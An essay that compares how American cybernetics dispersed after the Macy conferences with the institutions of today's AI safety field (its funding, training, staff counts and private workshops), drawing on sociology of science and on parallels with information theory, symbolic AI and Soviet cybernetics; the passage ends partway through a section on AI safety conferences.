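# What the Fate of Cybernetics Suggests About AI Safety's Informal Institutions

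## What was cybernetics, and what does a research field need to last?

Cybernetics is the study of feedback, control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues coined the word in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman", and Wiener's book *Cybernetics* made it famous the following year. For about two decades the subject attracted some of the best-known scientists in the United States. Its ideas spread to computing, engineering, psychology and family therapy, but it never became a lasting academic field of its own.

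AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Like cybernetics, it grew up around a few admired founders, a few donors and much private conversation. It now employs at least a thousand people, and cybernetics is one possible precedent for how it might develop. Few writers have compared the two fields directly, and their comparisons are brief, so most of the parallels are inferences from two separate histories.

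### Feedback, from thermostats to people

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room near 20°C by switching the heater on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. The room loses half a degree every ten minutes with the heater off and gains a full degree every ten minutes with it on. It takes twenty minutes to cool and ten to warm up, so the heater runs a third of the time. Then someone opens a window, and the room loses heat twice as fast. It now cools in ten minutes and takes twenty to warm up, so the heater runs two thirds of the time, and the temperature stays between the same two limits. The thermostat does this without representing the window. It compares one measurement with a target and acts on the difference, and that action changes the next measurement.

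Engineers call this negative feedback, because the correction opposes the error. They had relied on it since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. Andrew Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the new step in the 1940s was to generalize it as far as it would go. During the war Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as closing a gap, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which applied a single analysis to self-correcting machines, animals and people.

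Cybernetics was appealing partly because it made purpose a respectable scientific idea. It let people say that an animal acts for the sake of a goal without implying that a future event causes a present one. In a feedback loop, the target is there from the start, and the system moves toward it through ordinary cause and effect.

Each profession also found its own use for the idea. Engineers could apply their existing mathematics to nerves and muscles. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had modeled neurons as simple switches and proved that networks of them could carry out logical operations. McCulloch also showed that neurons wired in a circle could keep one another firing without a new signal from outside, and the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie noticed how much this resembled the repetitive behavior of neurotic patients. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and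 Gregory Bateson studied groups in which everyone reacts to everyone else, so it makes little sense to pick one person as the cause. Mead hoped above all for a common language abstract enough to let people from different disciplines work together on human problems.

### The Macy conferences and after

The circle formed before cybernetics had a name. In May 1942 two officers of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a New York charity that supported medical research, gathered about twenty people for a meeting on "cerebral inhibition". The official topics were hypnosis and the conditioned reflex. McCulloch, Rosenblueth, Mead and Bateson attended.

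After the war, the foundation paid for the Macy conferences, ten meetings on feedback that McCulloch chaired from March 1946 to April 1953. Wiener's book came out midway through the series, and the physicist Heinz von Foerster then proposed "Cybernetics" as the meetings' title. According to Umpleby's *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), only the last five have written proceedings.

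In 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a separate subject. Umpleby treats it as the point where people who wanted to understand the brain separated from people who wanted to write useful programs, and the two groups had little contact afterwards. Cybernetics still did well for some years. Von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and it was the leading American center for the subject through the 1960s. A lunch club of officials and businessmen in Washington founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. But at the society's first conference, later that decade, Mead was already speaking of the movement in the past tense, saying "the whole thing fragmented". Von Foerster retired in 1976, and the society held no meetings in the last years of the 1970s. After it revived, it usually had fewer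 than 400 members.

Stuart Umpleby took a doctorate at Illinois, counts himself among the laboratory's graduates and later served as the society's president. He writes as an insider, and his history follows the biological and social branches more closely than the engineering one. Pickering also says the field flourished only into the 1960s, but he judges it less harshly, describing it as mutating ever since. On either account, the word "cybernetics" declined as the name of a general science from about the late 1960s. Historians give several explanations for this.

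### AI safety and its size

Wiener was also a forerunner of AI safety. In a 1960 essay he warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats this warning as an early statement of existential risk from AI. Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good called for an association to discuss machines more intelligent than people, but nobody founded one for at least two decades.

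The first lasting organizations date from the 2000s. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* starts that period with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff first meant to build a friendly AI and later turned to reducing the danger of an unfriendly one. The other early center was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led at Oxford. It lasted from 2005 to 2024, according to its final report, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

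Some early AI safety work took place at a university. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were among the first to get superintelligent AI discussed in academic journals, as Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recalls. But most of the field's early growth happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built "their own intellectual ecosystem", leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces how the ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It also places the field's origins close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

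Some definitions of AI safety are broader than others. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but they find that it doesn't match how many people in the field talk. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) consider only "AI existential safety", which concerns risks at least as grave as human extinction. Both definitions include alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

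The newest field-wide count of people and organizations is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 67 active technical organizations with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, and 49 policy, governance and advocacy organizations with another 500. The total is about 1,100 people, compared with the same author's 2022 estimate of 400. Technical staff grew by about 21 percent a year on the fitted curve. Only 13 of the listed technical organizations date from before 2020, so most are younger today than the Macy series was when it ended.

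These are rough estimates. McAleese searched for organizations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, and then made an admittedly intuitive guess at the number for each. The growth curve is also flawed because it assigns each organization its current staff count for every year since it opened, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, while the curve shows about 50. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went upward, and suggested that the current total might be too low by half or more. People who do safety work in an ordinary computer science department, or in a company team with some other name, are easy to miss.

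Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on how a safety job is defined. McAleese gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and 10 in governance. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson roughly counted the safety staff at the leading developers and concluded in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. A summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at four companies, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain the eightfold difference at OpenAI, so the two writers probably mean different things by a safety job. Counting only direct work on alignment gives a smaller number again. A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, guessed "a few hundred people" in all.

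Publications have grown much faster than staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at a set of machine learning and AI ethics conferences and found that the number on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. About 600 specialists could hardly have written all of these papers. Many of the authors are plausibly machine learning researchers who work on safety some of the time and would be missed by a list of safety organizations.

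### What sociologists say a new field needs

Good's call for an association had no effect for decades, which would not surprise sociologists of science. In a 1966 article on the origins of psychology, Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins argued that a field starts when people can make a career of it. The ideas for an experimental science of the mind were available in several countries in the nineteenth century, but the science took off in Germany. Young physiologists there who had poor prospects of a chair in their own subject moved into philosophy, where chairs were easier to get, and brought their laboratory methods with them. This created a new occupation, the experimental psychologist, and students expected to enter it. Ben-David and Collins distinguished founders, who trained people to call themselves psychologists, from forerunners, who had the ideas but left no such successors.

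Nicholas Mullins, another American sociologist, focused more on the order in which a field develops. Writing in the early 1970s about molecular biology and schools of sociology, he described how scattered individuals first form a network, whose members write to one another and swap drafts, and then a cluster, where a few of them gather in one place with students and a shared program. Some clusters become specialties, with regular posts, journals and a supply of recruits that no longer depends on personal connections. Going by Umpleby's history, the Macy group looks like a network and von Foerster's laboratory like a cluster. American cybernetics as a whole does not seem to have become a specialty.

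The most general account is Frickel and Gross's *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), which defines a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. They propose that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it can get money and jobs, if its members describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field, and if they have places to meet possible recruits. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), in discussing the theory, lists laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments among these places. Movements are temporary by definition, so it matters whether they leave something stable behind.

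People in AI safety have known about this theory since at least 2014, when MIRI published Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Frickel called it largely a mistake to think that the best new ideas drive science. In this account, ideas win when their champions organize support for them. He also acknowledged that the evidence consists mostly of case studies, which cannot by themselves establish general laws. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* goes further and argues that the theory's four propositions amount to a list of helpful conditions, with little explanation of how any of them helps. That is a fair objection to using the theory for prediction, but it matters less if the aim is only to know where to look.

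Together, the three accounts suggest six functions that people must keep performing if a field is to outlive its founders, though none of the sociologists gives the full list. Employing and training come from Ben-David and Collins, recruiting and funding mainly from Frickel and Gross, and publishing from Mullins's last stage. Judging work is implicit in all three, because a field has to decide who gets posts and prestige, and if it has no standards of its own it must borrow another field's. Most of the cybernetics examples below come from Umpleby's history, and many of the others come from *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field.

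| Function | What to look for | Cybernetics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Ways for outsiders to meet members and join | Invitations to the Macy conferences | Web forums, career advice, open conferences |
| Training | Newcomers learning from experienced researchers | Biological Computer Laboratory | Mentoring programs such as MATS and SPAR |
| Employing | Paid posts in which this work is the job | A few centers; most people stayed in their home disciplines | Company teams, nonprofit and government institutes, some university groups |
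| Funding | Money that is likely to continue | Macy Foundation, government grants | AI companies, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK AI Security Institute |
| Publishing | Outlets that members read and outsiders can find | Macy proceedings, *Journal of Cybernetics* | Machine learning conferences, web forums |
| Judging | Accepted ways to tell good work from bad | Largely the standards of the home disciplines | Conference review, personal reputation, machine-checked proofs in some mathematics |

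An entry in the table is evidence only that someone performs the function today. A mentoring program with one donor and a university department with a permanent budget both count as training, but the department is more likely to still exist in twenty years.

On the AI safety side, the evidence is thinnest for the function of judging. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of research practice, partly because Ahmed and colleagues had found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly and let outsiders check their claims. Mathematics is in a better position. *Math for AI safety* describes a public collection of safety-related results with computer-verified proofs. A verified proof shows that a theorem is true, though people still have to argue about whether the theorem makes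 any AI system safer.

### Survival and coherence

A field can perform all six functions and still lose its intellectual coherence, meaning agreement on its central problems, concepts and standards of evidence. Survival is institutional. A field survives if its posts, programs, journals and grants continue after the first generation leaves. Cybernetics did badly on both, and Umpleby reports the two failures separately. University programs closed when their founders retired, and there was "never agreement on fundamentals" among the people who ran them.

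A field's institutions can also separate from its intellectual program. In the early 1970s the American Society for Cybernetics lost a dispute with the publisher of its own journal. The journal continued without the society and for some years no longer represented the people who had started it. It printed mostly engineering, while cybernetics was increasingly turning to biology and the social sciences. In 1987 the society's members decided to concentrate almost entirely on "second-order cybernetics", which studies the observer along with the system observed. The society gained a clearer common program, but its membership fell to about a hundred.

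AI safety already has examples of organizations and their research lasting for different lengths of time. The Future of Humanity Institute closed, but the concepts its staff worked on are more widely used than ever. MIRI still exists, but McAleese dates the end of its technical research to 2024 and counts it as an advocacy group from that year. The rise to 1,282 papers in a year is mainly evidence of the field's survival. It shows that conferences accept the work and that researchers can build a publication record on it. The rise would look much the same whether those papers belonged to one research program or to a dozen with little in common except the word "safety".

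## Why did cybernetics disperse?

Most explanations for the decline of cybernetics emphasize either that cyberneticians had few permanent posts and left few successors, or that they never agreed on what they were studying. In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), the most detailed history of the American movement, Ronald Kline also considers the reputation of the word itself important. These explanations are compatible, so the history of cybernetics alone can't show which of them matters most. Comparing it with three related fields helps. Information theory shared the period and some of the people, symbolic artificial intelligence began in a similar way, and Soviet cybernetics shared the name.

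### Few posts and few successors

Margaret Mead said that "the whole thing fragmented" in a 1968 paper, one of the earliest accounts of the failure, which Umpleby quotes at length. She recalled that the Macy group had expected to go on to "real interdisciplinary research". Wiener's book fascinated intellectuals, and for a while its ideas seemed likely to become a general way of thinking, but they never did. Mead was describing the breakup more than explaining it, but she had already seen it by 1968, so nothing that happened in the 1970s can have caused it.

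Umpleby suggests that the movement may never have come together because people stayed in their home disciplines. Between Macy meetings, a neurophysiologist went back to other neurophysiologists, who decided on promotions and whose students wanted to become neurophysiologists too. Universities were organized by discipline, which helps explain why so few cybernetics programs outlasted their founders. Umpleby adds that established disciplines often see a field that cuts across them as a threat.

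He traces roughly four research traditions from the original group, each with its own professional home.

| Founders | Where their work went | Main professional societies |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing and John von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery, American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Norbert Wiener | Electrical engineering, especially automatic control | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
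| Warren McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead | Anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics, a group within the International Sociological Association |

The people in computing and engineering joined large professions where they did not need the word "cybernetics". Those who kept the word were mostly interested in minds, societies and observers, and they had far fewer jobs to offer students. Cybernetics did not always last in the disciplines its members returned to, either. In anthropology, Mead's discipline, it had faded by the 1970s, according to the History of Anthropology Review.

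Later researchers reinvented ideas from cybernetics, which is one sign that training had broken down. Umpleby's example is the Santa Fe Institute, a research center whose writers on complex systems rarely refer to cybernetics. People don't usually reinvent worthless ideas, so this looks more like a failure of teaching than of the ideas.

Pickering agrees about the institutions. In *Pickering's Cybernetics* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Cybernetics Society in Britain, he called "regularising the social basis" the great unsolved problem of the field. He could picture the conferences, art shows, academic units and new curriculums that would keep the right people talking to one another, but he didn't know how to create them. He said he had tried it in a small way, and that it worked very well before it fizzled out.

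Most of Pickering's talk, however, was about how cybernetics lost its appeal. In the early days people watched the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's robot tortoises on television and went out on Saturday nights to hear Gordon Pask, who built machines that responded to their users. Since the 1970s, in Pickering's view, cyberneticians have dropped most of the machines in favor of management, governance, conversation and ethics. They have also ignored possible allies in philosophy, the arts and the social study of science. This may explain why the field never recovered, but it mostly describes a period after Mead's remark. Pickering also has a stake in this explanation, since the remedy he proposes is largely his own version of cybernetics.

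### No agreement on fundamentals

Pickering's experience as a historian supports a different explanation. In the late 1990s he read the work of Walter, Pask, Bateson, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby and the management theorist Stafford Beer, hoping to find the essence their writings shared. He now calls this "a mad project", because each of them had been doing something different. He says that he made up the common story in his book *The Cybernetic Brain*, and that it left out some of their work.

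The disagreements were already obvious at the Macy conferences. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Cybernetics Moment by Ronald R. Kline*, a debate at one meeting about whether the brain was digital turned into a debate about what "digital" meant. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider eventually ended it by saying, "We will use the words as best we can." Wiener doubted that his mathematics applied to the social sciences, the part of the subject Mead cared about most. He thought social scientists lacked long enough runs of consistent data for his theory of prediction, according to Swann's *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, another review of Kline's book. He did not object to their borrowing the general principles.

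In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, Eric Dent tried to explain why cybernetics and the other systems sciences stayed so varied. According to Umpleby, who later wrote on the subject with him, Dent argued that after the Second World War, researchers in these fields departed from classical science along eight dimensions: causality, determinism, relationships, holism, environment, self-organization, reflexivity and observation. A classical physicist could treat causes as running in one direction, study a part by itself and ignore the person doing the measuring. Every systems researcher gives up at least one of these simplifications, but they don't all give up the same ones.

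An engineer designing an autopilot, for example, has to account for circular causes but can ignore the observer. A family therapist may think that the therapist's presence in the room changes everything. Each has good reason to consider the other's main question irrelevant. Even if researchers only had to choose whether to stress each of Dent's eight dimensions, they could depart from classical science in 255 ways. In Dent's account, researchers in each systems field settled on their own combination, then developed their own vocabulary, methods and results. The fields had little in common beyond their departure from classical science.

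This explains why the parts of cybernetics differed, but not why the field dispersed. Psychology in the 1950s included both behaviorists, who avoided discussing the inner life, and followers of Freud, who focused on it, yet it still had departments, degrees and a professional association. Disagreement on fundamentals may break up a field only if nothing else holds it together. Dent was also working backwards from a breakup that had already happened, and a list of eight dimensions could fit almost any pattern of disagreement.

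### An overused word

*Cybernetics* had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to Stephan's *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, a review that shares its title with Kline's book. *Cybernetics* was dense and mathematical, and many buyers probably never read it. Through the 1950s, the word "cybernetics" also helped people win research grants. Science-fiction writers and L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, took it up too. Wiener disliked both uses and had a lawyer demand that Hubbard's foundation stop using his name.

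Popularity brought "dilution and distortion", according to the British Society for Literature and Science's *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment*. Many of the first generation's mathematicians and physical scientists responded by trying to separate real science from its imitators, which sociologists call boundary work. Stephan writes that by 1964 many people could see that the term "cybernetics" was overused. Attempts to apply cybernetics in biology and sociology had often disappointed.

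Grey Walter, himself a cybernetician, complained that a cybernetic theorem had rarely "predicted a novel effect or explained a mysterious one". This criticism was more serious than the charge of being fashionable. If cyberneticians had regularly made surprising and correct predictions, their colleagues would probably have tolerated the science fiction.

Kline also argues that cybernetics suffered from its own success. Words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into everyday speech, and a specialist in feedback has less to offer once everyone talks about it. In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (Issues in Science and Technology), David Auerbach describes Kline's cybernetics as too many things at once, including a research field, a philosophy, a buzzword, a fad and a theory of automation. Praise or criticism of any one of them affected the rest.

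Finally, Kline points to age. The founders died or went back to their own disciplines, and younger scientists were less sympathetic, so the movement faded without a single turning point. But founders die in every field, so we still have to explain why the next generation went elsewhere, which brings us back to jobs and training.

### Information theory's narrower question

Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948, the same year Wiener's book came out. Both men were mathematicians who had worked on military problems during the war, and they arrived at similar measures of information at about the same time. Shannon also took part in the Macy conferences. But Wiener wanted to know how organisms and machines cope with their surroundings, while Shannon asked how to send a message efficiently and reliably over a noisy channel, and deliberately ignored what the message meant.

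Suppose someone has to transmit the results of 1,000 flips of a biased coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Sending 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes 1,000 binary digits, or bits. A better code groups the flips into pairs and gives the most common pair the shortest label: 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. The labels average 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.29 bits, so the 500 pairs take about 645 bits.

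Shannon's theory also sets a minimum average length for any code that lets the receiver recover every flip. The average information in one flip is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the minimum for the whole series is about 470 bits. Codes that group the flips into longer blocks can get arbitrarily close to this minimum.

An engineer who shortens the message from 645 bits to 500 has made progress, and others can see this without agreeing about minds, purposes or the unity of science. Cyberneticians had no such measure for comparing McCulloch's model of a nerve net with Bateson's account of a family. Auerbach considers this difference the main reason that information theory lasted longer. Information theory was a technical framework, while cybernetics was a loose interdisciplinary program that resisted exact formulation. The comparison strongly supports the view that weak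 coherence damaged cybernetics.

Information theory also weakens the argument that cybernetics dispersed because its name was overused. "Information" was just as fashionable as "cybernetics", and Swann, citing Kline, reports that by 1972 people were using it in at least thirty-nine senses. Shannon himself warned in a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon", that people were applying the theory too freely. The theorems did not depend on the popular meanings, so the overuse did not hurt them. Overuse was probably more dangerous to cybernetics because it had no agreed core of results that critics could separate from the hype.

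Umpleby's point about home disciplines also needs qualifying. Information theorists mostly stayed in their home disciplines, yet their field lasted without separate departments. A large share of them were in electrical engineering, where colleagues had telephone lines and radio links to improve and could recognize a useful result. Members of the Macy group returned to at least half a dozen disciplines, which had different ideas of what counted as a useful result. Wiener's mathematics of prediction and control also did well in electrical engineering because engineers there could recognize its usefulness, but after the 1950s most engineers who worked on feedback no longer called it cybernetics.

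Information theory's narrowness limited its influence. Auerbach notes in Issues in Science and Technology that it has had much less effect on biology, physiology and robotics, the subjects that interested Wiener most. Cyberneticians could perhaps have kept their field alive by limiting it to theorems about signals, but then it would not have answered the questions that brought the Macy group together. Pickering wants cybernetics to become broader, while the history of information theory suggests that breadth contributed to the field's dispersal. Both views could be right if breadth attracts people to a field and a narrower core gives them a reason to stay.

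### Symbolic AI's laboratories and students

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach to artificial intelligence for its first few decades, used programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Like the Macy group, its founders began with a charity's money and a small invited meeting. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). John McCarthy, one of the organizers, later wrote in a book review that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He called its emphasis on analog feedback misguided, and said he had also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reproduces part of the review.

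In 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they agreed to help supervise six graduate students in mathematics. AI therefore had students soon after the field was named.

Large sums followed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research. The office's first director was Licklider, who had cut short the Macy debate about the word "digital". Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing program at MIT, spent about a third of its annual $2.3 million on AI, or roughly a hundred Dartmouth grants a year. ARPA also built up AI research at Carnegie Tech and Stanford, and graduate enrollment at the main centers grew quickly over the next decade.

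AI's students stayed in the field. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes a 1977 international AI conference that drew nearly 1,000 people. Six of its nine invited papers came from three Dartmouth participants (Herbert Simon, Minsky and McCarthy), two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those two. In Ben-David and Collins's terms, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy were founders. Von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois also produced graduates, but far fewer universities wanted to hire cyberneticians than AI researchers.

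Haigh also reports that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, around the time that the American Society for Cybernetics stopped meeting. Over the 1970s, "artificial intelligence" became more common in books while "cybernetics" became much rarer. Membership and word counts are crude measures, and many of the new members may have been curious programmers instead of AI researchers. But the gap between the two fields is so large that flaws in the measures are very unlikely to explain it.

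All of this supports Umpleby's emphasis on posts and training, and it counts against explanations that rely on hype. AI researchers made promises at least as extravagant as those of the cyberneticians. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to do every human job in organizations in "much less than 25 years". AI also had its science-fiction villains, including the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. AI's early methods conspicuously failed to deliver what Simon had promised, as Haigh points out, but the field kept growing.

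In a 2010 article, Peter Cariani, a later writer sympathetic to cybernetics, says that the supporters of symbolic AI controlled national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research" (quoted in Rodemann and Bailie, 2025, *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*). ARPA did give large sums to well-connected groups without competitive review, which put outsiders at a disadvantage, but it is harder to establish whether anyone set out to cut off funding for cybernetics. Von Foerster's laboratory kept its government money until the early 1970s, when Congress restricted military funding of research that had no military purpose. The leading AI laboratories faced the same kind of restriction, but AI had by then spread to many other universities, which had never depended on those large contracts.

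AI's founders also had good timing. Universities were creating computer science departments in the 1960s, and the MIT, Stanford and Carnegie laboratories helped build three of the best. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* describes AI and computer science as having grown up together. Cyberneticians had no comparable new profession to join. Early AI researchers also had a clearer test of success. A program either proved a theorem or failed to, and in 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Clifford Shaw had one that could prove theorems from a famous work of logic. The test was less exact than Shannon's limit and a poor measure of how close they were to general intelligence, but it gave graduate students projects they could finish.

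AI's institutions outlasted the method they were built around. Today's systems rely on neural networks, which descend in part from the work of McCulloch and Pitts, and researchers develop them in laboratories that use the name McCarthy chose, artificial intelligence. Cybernetics contributed some of the ideas that succeeded, but people developed those ideas in its rivals' departments.

### Soviet cybernetics and state support

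Soviet critics at first dismissed cybernetics as a "bourgeois science". After Stalin's death, mathematicians and military engineers campaigned to rehabilitate it, and some people came to hope it would supply the theory for running a planned economy. The government funded it generously. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences created a council on cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov opened an Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv in 1962, and around 1970 universities in Kyiv and Moscow established faculties with "cybernetics" in their names. American officials worried about a "cybernetics gap", and their worry helped bring about the American Society for Cybernetics.

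Soviet cyberneticians had what Umpleby and Pickering found missing in the West, including public money, permanent posts and places to train students. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how reformers valued cybernetics as an objective language for discussing matters that official ideology had made dangerous, and how geneticists, whose science the state had suppressed, could continue their research under the heading of cybernetics. Structural linguists and mathematical economists did the same.

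Everyone had a reason to join Soviet cybernetics and little reason to define it strictly. Then officials adopted its language too, and the language lost most of its critical force. Gerovitch judges that Soviet cybernetics had become a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s.

This is good evidence that posts and money would not have given American cybernetics a common intellectual program. They might have made matters worse by rewarding people in unrelated fields for adopting the label. But institutions did preserve the name in the Kyiv institute and the university faculties, which outlived the Soviet Union, although their members mostly work on computing and applied mathematics.

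The Soviet case is not a clean experiment, because scientists there stretched the word partly for protection, which American researchers needed less. Americans had a milder version of the same incentive, since mentioning cybernetics could help them get a grant. In both countries the label became more useful for these purposes as it became less precise, but it eventually became too vague to be of much use in scientific work.

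### Missing institutions or weak coherence?

The order of events suggests that weak coherence damaged cybernetics before the closure of its programs did. The split at Dartmouth came in 1956, and scientists were calling cybernetics a fad within a few years. Mead spoke of fragmentation while the Illinois laboratory was still in one of its most productive periods. The closures came too late to have caused the breakup, but they made it much harder to reverse, because hardly anyone was left whose job was to teach the subject or settle its fundamentals.

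The lack of institutions probably explains more of cybernetics' final disappearance. Symbolic AI survived broken promises, and Soviet cybernetics kept its name even though the name had no clear meaning. Information theory didn't need its own departments, but electrical engineers still hired and promoted people for working on it. In all three cases, somebody paid for the work and trained newcomers. A field can apparently last a long time without agreeing on much, as psychology has, but it is hard to find one that lasted without jobs.

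The two weaknesses also reinforced each other. A university cannot offer a degree until someone decides what every student should know, and the cyberneticians had not agreed on this. Without degrees, few young researchers had a reason to spend their careers seeking an answer. Assigning each weakness a percentage of the blame would therefore be false precision.

The comparisons are limited because there are only four cases, counting American cybernetics, and at least as many proposed causes. The cases are also not independent, because McCarthy defined AI partly against cybernetics, AI researchers competed with cyberneticians for money, and Soviet enthusiasm led to American support. Fields that differed from cybernetics in only one respect would be more informative, such as a group with equally scattered interests that managed to get its own departments in the 1950s. Without cases like that,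 the history of cybernetics is better evidence of how a field can disperse than of which other fields will.

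## Do AI safety's private workshops and online forums repeat the Macy pattern?

AI safety's workshops resemble the Macy conferences in that organizers choose who attends, some of the same people keep coming back, and much of what they say stays private. But people in AI safety also talk on public web forums and at open conferences, and they now have a journal. Someone with no contacts in the field can read much of the discussion and join in, which was never possible with the Macy group.

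### How the Macy meetings worked

The Macy conferences had a stable core group, which invited guests to each meeting. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, an essay for the American Society for Cybernetics, suggests that the series may have depended most on Frank Fremont-Smith, an officer of the Macy Foundation, and the social scientist Lawrence Frank. Some famous participants had smaller parts than people now assume. Shannon came to three meetings, and Wiener and von Neumann missed the last three.

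Core members often invited people they knew or people who shared their outlook. Whitaker thinks this kept the group divided into the same camps throughout the series, and the fiercest arguments set neurologists and psychologists against mathematicians and engineers. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave an eagerly awaited talk on perception that led only to a heated argument, and his colleague Molly Harrower eventually resigned from the group. Some guests did not want to return, including Max Delbrück, a geneticist invited at von Neumann's request, who strongly disliked the experience.

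Early on, members of the Macy group said that their ideas would matter to economics and political science, but no economists or political scientists took part. Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, the best known of the sociologists who later popularized systems thinking, had no contact with the group beyond a side meeting before the second conference.

Neither Whitaker nor Umpleby mentions the conferences taking in any students. Whitaker describes the participants as already eminent, and says they mainly wanted to see what the new ideas could do for their own research. They remained mathematicians and psychologists, and none left calling themselves a cybernetician. According to McCulloch's closing summary, the members' most notable agreement was that they knew one another a bit better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". Whitaker argues that the ten conferences added little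 to the ideas of the 1942 meeting except a name and some information theory.

This may be slightly harsh. Whitaker was correcting a rosy legend, and Fremont-Smith had wanted an experiment in conversation between disciplines, which does not have to produce a new discipline. The meetings also had an important indirect result in the Illinois laboratory, which did train students. Von Foerster, who edited the proceedings, started it after a sabbatical year working with McCulloch and Rosenblueth. But the laboratory opened five years after the last conference and depended on his personal connections.

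Historians have struggled to find out what happened at the first five Macy meetings because hardly anyone documented them. Two writers from the same society disagree even about when Ross Ashby, one of the most famous cyberneticians, attended. Umpleby lists him among the people at the conferences of the late 1940s, but Whitaker says he attended only the ninth, in the 1950s.

### From Puerto Rico to the Alignment Workshops

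AI safety's early conferences followed similar rules. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers to San Juan to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. The organizers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) lists one attendee as an "invited participant" who signed the open letter that circulated there. The letter came with a list of research priorities, so people who had not attended could at least see which problems the participants considered important. Whitaker describes nothing comparable from the Macy group.

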